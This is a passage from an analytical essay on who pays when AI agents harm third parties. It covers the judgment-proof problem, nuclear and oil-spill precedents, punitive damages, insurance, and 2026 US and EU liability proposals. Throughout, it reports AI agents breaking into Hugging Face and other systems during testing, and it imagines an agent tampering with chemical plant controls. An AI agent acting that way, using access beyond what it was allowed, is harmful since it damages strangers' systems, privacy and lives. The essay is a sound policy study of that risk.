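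The victims of the 2026 breaches fit none of these descriptions. Hugging Face had to pay for a clean-up, and any loss the Medicare patients suffered was a loss of privacy. Schemes for physical injury cover neither, and no fund for harm by AI agents appears to be open to claims. Hugging Face might recover something from its insurer, if it has suitable cover. The person who lost a place in a fitness class would have to rely on the gym or the developer to put things right, since the loss was far too small to take to court.

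## Whether developers could pay for a very large loss

A developer could easily compensate somebody whose place in a fitness class its agent took, but it probably could not pay for $1 trillion of damage. The system that caused the damage could still pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, which compares everybody's gains with everybody's losses. If a billion people had each gained $1,500 from the system, they could cover the whole loss with $1,000 each and still be ahead. But a victim cannot realistically sue a billion users. The victim can sue the developer, but it collected only part of what its users gained and has probably spent most of that.

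### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied injurers who owe more in damages than they can pay. Shareholders generally lose no more than they invested, so victims cannot collect the unpaid damages from them.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and each year its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the full $1 trillion after a disaster but could pay only $50 billion. Its expected payment is therefore $50 million a year, or 5 per cent of the expected harm.

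A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would halve the chance of disaster and prevent $500 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. But it would save the developer only $25 million in damages, so a developer that thinks only about money would leave it out. The price of the service also includes only a twentieth of the expected harm, so people use it too much. After a disaster, victims would get 5 cents for each dollar they lost, and no sum could compensate the people who died.

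The developer also has no financial reason to limit the size of the disaster. If the harm rose from $1 trillion to $5 trillion, the developer's expected damages would still be $50 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made this point in Noema, using the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

Saving in advance does little to help the victims. If users paid the full $1 billion of expected harm into a fund every year, the fund would take 1,000 years to reach $1 trillion. If the disaster came in the tenth year, the fund would hold about $10 billion.

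### What victims could collect

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dominate the most advanced AI, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. Ramakrishnan thinks some harms their models might cause would bankrupt even the richest of them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so a $1 trillion judgment would take ten years of profits at that rate. Alphabet could probably survive a loss of tens of billions of dollars, but victims can reach its wealth only if they have a claim against Alphabet itself. A parent company does not generally owe its subsidiaries' debts, so a large firm can put a risky activity into a small subsidiary.

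OpenAI and Anthropic are less able to pay for a very large loss than Google and Meta. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises an argument by the journalist Jason Koebler, who observed that Google and Meta can subsidise AI with advertising, and that the leading developers have repeatedly raised new cash. Investors who are happy to pay for growth would be much less likely to put in money to compensate victims.

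A developer's valuation is also a poor guide to what its victims could collect. Character.ai, which lets people talk to chatbots, reached a $1 billion valuation in 2023. Several families then sued it, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves. Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle five of the cases, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Google, Alphabet and the company's two founders were also likely to settle, according to Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, would come from Character.ai.

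Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and named high costs and possible litigation liabilities among the causes. It had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December the company announced winning bids of more than $32 million for its platform and $20 million from Disney for assets including a licence to some of its intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If the court approves both sales at hearings on 7 and 8 December, they will bring in about 5 per cent of the company's 2023 valuation.

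Character.ai asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), published before the auction raised the price, reported that the buyer's contract also requires a court finding that the buyer has no liability for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots. If the court agrees, people with open claims would have to share the sale money with the company's other creditors or find another defendant. The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a new lawsuit against Character.ai two months before the bankruptcy. The early court papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the court would treat such lawsuits.

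Character.ai is an imperfect example, because running costs seem to have contributed more to its failure than damages did, and the children were users rather than third parties. But a third party with an unresolved claim would be in the same queue of creditors. A legislature could help by ranking injured people ahead of lenders, which would also give lenders a reason to check a developer's safety before lending.

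### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would not fully cover a major reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without that coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy $60 million of private insurance, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

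The industry now provides nearly all the cover. Each nuclear plant must have $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. This adds up to about $16 billion. Above that, the owners owe nothing, and Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public.

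No American accident has come close to the cap. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs. But in 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, with about $70 billion to dismantle the plant and about $120 billion for compensation and cleaning up the surrounding area. The $120 billion is more than seven times the American cap. If an American accident caused that much harm, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the difference.

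In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld the cap against a challenge by people who lived near planned reactors. It reasoned partly that the public got a fair substitute for its ordinary right to sue, including a guaranteed fund and Congress's promise. People who live near a reactor are strangers to it much as Medicare patients are strangers to OpenAI's agents, so the ruling may interest legislators who want to cap AI developers' liability.

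The shared payments bring compensation closer to the Kaldor-Hicks ideal, because companies that gain from nuclear power pay for an accident they did not cause. They also give each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. The arrangement would be harder to copy in AI, where far fewer companies could share the cost. Five developers that each contributed their entire $50 billion would bankrupt themselves to raise $250 billion, a quarter of a $1 trillion loss.

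### The Deepwater Horizon spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted 87 days. American law capped liability for economic and environmental damage at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP, which operated the well, waived the cap and agreed to put $20 billion, more than 260 times the cap, into a fund for claims and other costs.

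In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, so the cap would not have protected it anyway. By 2018 BP estimated its total costs at about $65 billion, including fines and the clean-up. Two partners in the well had contributed about $5 billion. BP's shareholders bore most of the rest, and taxpayers bore some because BP could deduct many of the costs from its taxable income.

BP survived because it could sell oil fields and other property worth tens of billions of dollars and keep earning money from the rest. A $65 billion bill would bankrupt the developer with $50 billion. Its assets would probably also be harder to sell than BP's, because much of an AI company's value lies in its staff and prospects, and it can lose both quickly. Many of Character.ai's employees left because they doubted that the company would last.

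BP's ability to pay evidently did not make it careful enough. An injurer that can afford the damages has the right financial incentive to take care, but its managers may still underestimate the risk or care more about this year's costs.

### Punitive damages in smaller cases

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages to the victim's compensation when a smaller accident was a near miss for a catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

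A simplified version of the calculation, with one developer and one kind of smaller accident, is

punitive damages = e × p × (L − A) / q

where p is the yearly chance of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, A is what the developer could pay, and q is the yearly chance of the smaller accident. The factor e runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far precautions against the smaller accident would also prevent the disaster.

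For the developer with $50 billion, the expected harm it would never pay for, p × (L − A), is $950 million a year. Suppose a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, and the same precautions prevent both accidents, so e is 1. The punitive damages are $950 million divided by one tenth, or $9.5 billion. Including compensation, the developer now expects to pay about $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm. If the $100 million safeguard halves the chance of both accidents, it saves the developer about $500 million, so the developer buys it.

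This works only if smaller accidents are fairly common. If one happened every hundred years on average, the punitive damages would be $95 billion, which the developer, with $50 billion in assets, could not pay either. The method starts to fail when smaller accidents happen less often than about once in 50 years. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents as a warning.

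Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $200 million filter would stop every smaller accident but leave the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe unchanged. The developer would buy the filter to save $950 million in expected punitive damages. Weil acknowledges this problem and would give heavy weight to e. A court that knew the filter did not reduce the larger risk would set e near zero and award little or nothing in punitive damages. But the court would then lose its means of making the developer pay for that risk.

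A court would need good estimates of e and p for a disaster that has never happened. If it thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 1,000, it would award $950 million instead of $9.5 billion. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests ways for safety researchers to help make such calculations possible.

American courts would also be reluctant to grant the award. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. An award of $9.5 billion for a $10 million loss is 950 times the compensation.

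Even if the incentive worked perfectly, the money would go to the wrong people. Punitive damages normally go to the plaintiff, although some American states take a share. The company that lost $10 million would receive about $9.5 billion, while everyone else exposed to the larger risk would receive nothing. If the disaster then happened, the developer would have only about $40 billion left for its victims. A legislature could put the punitive damages into a fund for future victims, but that fund would also take about a thousand years, on average, to cover the loss.

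### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could increase the money available to victims before any accident happens by requiring developers to carry insurance. Suppose a developer must buy $200 billion of cover. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, a fair premium is $200 million a year. Victims could then collect $250 billion in total, or 25 cents for each dollar they lost. The insurer will halve the premium if it can see that the developer has the $100 million safeguard. The safeguard then saves the developer $100 million in premiums and $25 million in expected damages, which is more than it costs.

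If the insurer cannot see the safeguard, the premium stays the same and the developer goes back to saving only $25 million. For a $20 billion accident, the developer is now less careful than it would be without insurance, because the policy pays for everything. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Shavell also warned that such requirements can keep firms with few assets out of activities they should be allowed to take up. A small company with a useful and fairly safe model might not be able to afford $200 billion of cover.

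*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurers can charge riskier clients more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. But in some industries they have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to meet formal requirements without becoming safer. Trout expects insurance to do the most good against catastrophes that harm third parties rather than customers, because firms have little other reason to prevent them.

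Trout proposes a narrow insurance requirement that would cover only catastrophic risks and encourage the leading developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He does not think a broad requirement would be enough. Under his proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since a disaster could bankrupt both. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

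The main reply is that nobody can price a disaster that has never happened. Insurers would be as uncertain about p as a court awarding punitive damages, though they could revise premiums every year and would lose their own money if they guessed too low. The other difficulty is that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024, so together they could not have paid for a $1 trillion disaster. Insurance could still make developers more careful, but a government would have to provide most of the compensation.

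### Negligence when a developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because of the judgment-proof problem. Under negligence, even a developer that would go bankrupt in any disaster has a reason to take care, because taking care can free it from liability. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety regimes. The table adds the case with no safety regime and shows the costs.

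| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected damages if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, with its cost and the remaining harm totaling $400 million. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which costs it $60 million including expected damages, compared with $75 million for the advanced one. If a court treats the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer chooses that instead, because it pays $50 million and owes no damages. So negligence produces a better result than strict liability here, as Ramakrishnan argues.

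But if the court requires the comprehensive regime, as the Hand formula does, the developer goes back to the basic one, because it would rather risk its $5 billion than spend $200 million on safety. In this example, a court gets more care by requiring less than the ideal amount. Real courts are less predictable, and developers may spend more than they need to in order to protect their reputations. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* also finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, so economists have not settled which rule is better for an injurer that cannot pay.

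Negligence also leaves the victims with nothing if the developer adopts the advanced regime and the disaster happens anyway, whereas under strict liability they would share up to $5 billion. That would be only 2.5 cents per dollar of loss, so a society might reasonably give it up to halve the chance of disaster.

Weil objects that negligence cannot deal with behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence when a model does something that closely resembles a deliberate crime, which would help third parties who cannot find out how the developer trained the model.

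### Reasons not to look for danger

Ramakrishnan also worries that liability in general can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models, even though society relies heavily on developers to find those dangers. A developer that discovers a risk and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, possibly enough for punitive damages, while one that never looked can try to argue that nobody could have known.

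Courts can treat a failure to investigate as careless, and under strict liability ignorance is no defence. But neither rule gives a judgment-proof developer much reason to investigate. Suppose the developer with $50 billion could spend $30 million on a study that would find a free way to halve the chance of the $1 trillion disaster. The study would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million in expected liability, so the developer would not pay for it.

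Weil's punitive damages would make the study worth buying if its findings also prevented smaller accidents. The damages would also give the developer a new reason to be secretive, because its own estimate of p would be the plaintiff's best evidence for a larger award.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and calls for regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, had already disagreed with an earlier article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that gave tort law a subsidiary role. Weil argued that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. The argument is good for harms that developers can pay for. For a $1 trillion disaster, the developer with $50 billion would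 face only a twentieth of the risk it creates, unless punitive damages or insurance made up the difference.

Regulators could require the $100 million safeguard, if they knew about it, even when a developer would not find it profitable. But the safeguard would not compensate victims if it failed. Even if regulation cut the chance of the disaster to 1 in 10,000, victims would have only $50 billion to share if it happened, and the other $950 billion would come from taxpayers or go unpaid.

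## Who pays under current and proposed rules

When regulation fails to prevent harm, who bears the loss depends, in late 2026, on the country, the kind of loss and, under some proposals, the number of people killed. Three invented cases make the rules easier to compare. In the first, an AI agent enters a company's computer systems, and the company spends $2 million cleaning up. In the second, an agent copies a patient's health records, which distresses the patient but costs them no money. In the third, an agent tampers with the controls of a chemical plant, and the leak kills 100 neighbours, a loss of $1 billion if each statistical life is valued at $10 million. All the victims are strangers to the developer.

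### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In the United States, third parties harmed by AI mostly have to rely on state law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that they might have negligence and product liability claims (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Ohm expected years of confusing cases and would have preferred a clear statute. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

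Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under a law quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, which usually includes showing that the defendant was careless.

The hacked company faces a further obstacle, because courts in many states refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost customers when a leaking gas well drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The judges worried that such claims would have no natural limit. A company whose machines were entered by an agent has a stronger case than those businesses did, especially if the agent damaged its data, but it could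 still lose.

A Kaldor-Hicks defence of refusing the company's claim would have to show that lawsuits cost more than the carelessness they prevent. Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 per test and cuts the chance of a $2 million break-in from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The precaution prevents $160,000 of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. A developer that owes nothing for financial losses will skip it, at a net loss of $60,000 per test. If the company could sue, the developer would take the precaution, and at most 2 per cent of tests would end in a lawsuit. Refusing the claim is then the better rule only if each lawsuit costs more than $3 million.

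The company could also sue under the laws against hacking, but these usually require intent. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argued that only the first developer whose agents did this could plead ignorance, since every later developer would know what agents can do.

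The patient's claim is weaker. American courts disagree about whether people can sue over the exposure of private data if no identity theft or other loss follows. A Medicare patient in Australia could turn to a law, in effect since June 2025, that lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy. It covers only intentional or reckless invasions, so a merely careless developer would owe nothing under it.

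Anyone defending that result with the Kaldor-Hicks test has to add up the harm to all the patients. If an agent copies a million records and each patient would have paid $20 to prevent it, the total harm is $20 million, ten times the company's clean-up bill. No single patient would sue over $20, so without a class action the developer has little financial reason to protect them.

After the chemical leak, the families could recover damages for negligence if the developer had been careless. They could also try product liability, which American courts long ago extended to bystanders, but they would have to persuade a court that the agent was a product. A federal judge in Florida accepted a similar argument in 2025 when allowing claims against Character.ai to proceed. The families would usually also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the deaths. That requirement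 is close to the Hand formula, so they would bear the residual harm under either kind of claim. A defender of current law would have to show that strict liability would cost more in legal fees or lost public benefits than it would save.

### A lawsuit that asks for no damages

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face is not a party. LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which private plaintiffs cannot recover damages, and says it is entitled to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach. CNBC reported that this appears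 to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for what its rogue systems did.

To win, LASST has to show that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, which covers people who "knowingly and without permission" enter a computer system or cause somebody else to. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the company did not instruct the agents to target Hugging Face. LASST's complaint lists other intrusions, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. An attack before July would be good evidence that OpenAI knew the risk, but the RubyGems attack came to light only after the Hugging Face breach, so LASST may have trouble proving what the company knew at the time.

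If LASST wins, OpenAI will have to contain its agents better, but Hugging Face will still have paid for its own clean-up. The order would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test if the extra containment cost less than the harm from the break-ins it prevented. The New York court in the cement plant case instead let the harm continue as long as the company paid for it. Hugging Face could sue under California's hacking law, which lets the owner of a hacked system recover what it spent checking for damage, but Delangue said in the summer that he was not suing.

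### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove this without excessive difficulty, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. Victims can claim even if they never bought or used the product.

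Only human beings can claim, however, and only for certain losses. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The hacked company gets nothing under the directive. The patient gets nothing either, because the agent copied the records without destroying them, and an invasion of privacy does not count by itself. The patient may have a claim under the EU's data protection law, though that claim could easily be against the hospital that failed to secure the records.

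Under the EU's new product liability directive, the families of the people killed by the chemical leak could recover their losses from the manufacturer if the AI agent was defective. The previous directive allowed countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect, at no less than €70 million, but the new one has no such cap. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the families can claim against its importer or representative in the EU, which makes it harder for an American developer to avoid compensating third parties in Europe.

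A developer is still not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Courts might apply this to a model that behaves in a way its makers had never seen, much as the Utah court excused the blasting company over the mink. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into its own product is liable for it. The firm that profits then bears the cost, as it would under Keating's principle.

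Someone using the Kaldor-Hicks test to defend leaving out companies could argue that companies can insure themselves more cheaply than they can sue. But insurance only compensates the company and doesn't make the developer careful, so that person would also have to show that regulators, national negligence law or concern for their reputation already make developers careful enough with other firms' systems.

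### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped both the hacked company and the patient by making negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's carelessness had caused the harm. Companies and individuals could have used these rules for any loss that their national law recognised, including invasions of privacy.

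The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The withdrawal passes the Kaldor-Hicks test only if its gains outweigh any extra harm from less careful developers. Lower legal costs and useful services that developers would otherwise have withheld count as gains, but savings in damages do not, because victims lose what developers save.

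On 22 October 2026 the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split in the European Parliament over AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, who called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI firms to the maker of an exploding phone charger, which has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules.

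The centre-right is not entirely united. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, is among those who have pointed to gaps in the law. Kokalari's reply addresses only part of the complaint, because the Commission can fine developers under the AI Act but the money goes to the public budget. As with decoupled liability, the fine may make the developer more careful but leave the victim uncompensated.

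Van Sparrentak also wants any new law to cover the testing and development of AI. The Product Liability Directive probably would not help a European harmed by a test like OpenAI's, because a developer that runs an unreleased model on its own computers in California has not placed a product on the European market.

### A shield for disasters in Illinois

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect AI developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, including when AI helps somebody make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, and would lose the protection only if they caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Ordinary law would still apply below those thresholds, so the bill would change nothing for the hacked company or the patient. After the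 chemical leak, families who could prove only carelessness would recover nothing from the developer.

According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and backed a rival, SB 3261. The rival bill would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for some harms to children. The incident reports might at least help third parties find out who had harmed them.

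The shield could probably reduce risk if developers had to follow strong safety plans, but Munis found no means of enforcement in the bill. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores fault, so a shield for everything short of recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible".

The shield passes the Kaldor-Hicks test only if its gains exceed the net loss from the precautions developers would skip. Suppose a developer's agents have a 2 per cent chance each year of causing the chemical leak, and a $5 million safeguard would halve it, preventing $10 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer buys the safeguard, assuming that courts value each life at $10 million. Under the shield, a developer that has never studied the risk is careless but perhaps not reckless, so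 it can skip the safeguard and save $5 million. The neighbours bear an extra $10 million of expected harm, and society is $5 million worse off each year. To pass the test, the shield would have to create more than $5 million of other gains, for instance by encouraging the developer to offer a valuable service that it would have withheld for fear of a mistaken verdict.

The threshold can also discourage precautions. A careless accident that kills 90 people would cost the developer $900 million, while one that kills 150 would cost it nothing, so a precaution that reduced deaths from 150 to 90 would add $900 million to its bill. The shield also can't be defended as covering only losses that developers could never pay, since one with $50 billion could pay $1 billion in full.

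The Price-Anderson Act also limits liability for large disasters, but it guarantees the victims billions of dollars first. SB 3444 has no fund for victims. In April 2026 experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it does not appear to have become law.

### Strict liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for states to adopt that takes nearly the opposite approach. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The families of the 100 neighbours could recover damages however careful the developer had been. The hacked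 company and the patient would have only their existing claims, which the bill preserves.

If one developer's models cause 100 deaths in separate accidents over twelve months, the deaths together count as a catastrophe. A family whose relative died in January, in an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented, might have no claim until the hundredth person died in November. It is hard to see why the family's right to payment should depend on how many other people die later.

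Legal costs are a better reason for a threshold, because they can cancel out strict liability's advantage over negligence. A hundred families harmed by one leak can share much of the work of proving what happened, so the legal cost per dollar of compensation is likely to be lower than for a hundred separate small claims. A defender of the ARCH Act could therefore accept negligence for small harms and still argue that strict liability passes the Kaldor-Hicks test for large ones. This argument is much stronger for a single disaster than for scattered accidents, because each accident needs its own proof.

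The defender would also have to show that the harm the bill prevents outweighs the value of the models it discourages. This is hardest to show for a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers needed to run it. The developer would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or by versions that others derive from it. Because the developer may earn nothing from those people, it might not publish even a model whose public benefits far exceeded its expected harm.

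Deployers that are independent of the developer would owe nothing under the bill. The institute argues that developers often use contracts to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the models, and the bill would void such terms. De Chiara and colleagues found that a user who owes nothing has less reason to check an AI system's advice. But victims could still sue a careless deployer for negligence, so deployers should still have some reason to check.

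### Bills in Congress

At the hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". His support for new AI rules is at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Senators of both parties worried that strict rules would let China catch up. The Kaldor-Hicks test would count that as a cost, though most economic models of liability leave it out. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its tightly controlled economy.

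Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to 葉 (2026) in the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly have denied knowing that they could, and a court would have focused on its safeguards.

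The bill would help the company most. The federal hacking law mainly concerns damage to computers and the cost of repairing it, so it would probably do little for the patient. The families might benefit, because the agent reached the plant's controls by hacking. A Kaldor-Hicks defence of the bill would have to show that the extra care was worth more than the useful testing it discouraged. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. Unlike damages, a year in prison is a net loss under the test, because nobody else gains what the executive loses.

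Ohm recommended strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That would cover the families but not the patient, and would cover the company only if its systems counted as critical infrastructure.

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025 so that parents and other consumers could sue (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). According to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a claimant could show either that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not expressly define. In some cases a court could infer a defect from the harm itself, which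 would help strangers who cannot see how a developer trained its model.

The main sections of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* concern harm to a "business or consumer". The hacked company is a business, but it didn't buy the agent, and the neighbours of a chemical plant are not its consumers in the ordinary sense. A court might well include them, as American courts included bystanders under product liability, but with a clearer text the victims wouldn't have to argue the point.

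Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

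As in Shavell's example of the $100 accident, easier lawsuits increase the net gain only if they prevent harm worth more than the combined cost of the lawsuits and the extra care. The company's case might meet this condition, since one extra lawsuit over $2 million can prompt a cheap precaution. The patient's case would meet it more easily if many patients could sue together.

### The three cases compared

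The table shows who would bear the main loss in each case. "As now" means that the existing law of negligence and product liability would still apply.

| Rule | Company pays $2m to clean up | Patient's records exposed | 100 neighbours killed | What a Kaldor-Hicks defence has to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Developer if careless and the court accepts a financial loss; otherwise the company | Usually the patient | Developer if careless; otherwise the families | Strict liability would cost more in legal fees or lost benefits than it saves |
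| US product liability | Usually the company | Usually the patient | Developer if the design was defective; otherwise the families | The same |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The company | The patient | Manufacturer if the product was defective; otherwise the families | Other pressures make developers careful with business systems and private data |
| Withdrawn EU AI Liability Directive | Developer if careless, with easier proof | Developer if careless, with easier proof | Developer if careless, with easier proof | For the withdrawal: it saves more than the extra harm costs |
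| Illinois SB 3444 | As now | As now | The families, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | The shield creates gains larger than the harm from skipped precautions |
| ARCH Act | As now | As now | Developer, however careful | It prevents more harm than the value of the models it discourages |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developer if its safeguards were unreasonable | Probably the patient | Developer if its safeguards were unreasonable | The extra care is worth more than the testing it discourages |
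| AI LEAD Act | Developer if the system was defective, if the bill covers strangers | Unclear | Developer if the system was defective, if the bill covers strangers | The extra lawsuits prevent more harm than they cost |

The CLAIM Act is not in the table because its effect depends on which existing claim it makes easier.

### A federal duty of care and Altman's idea

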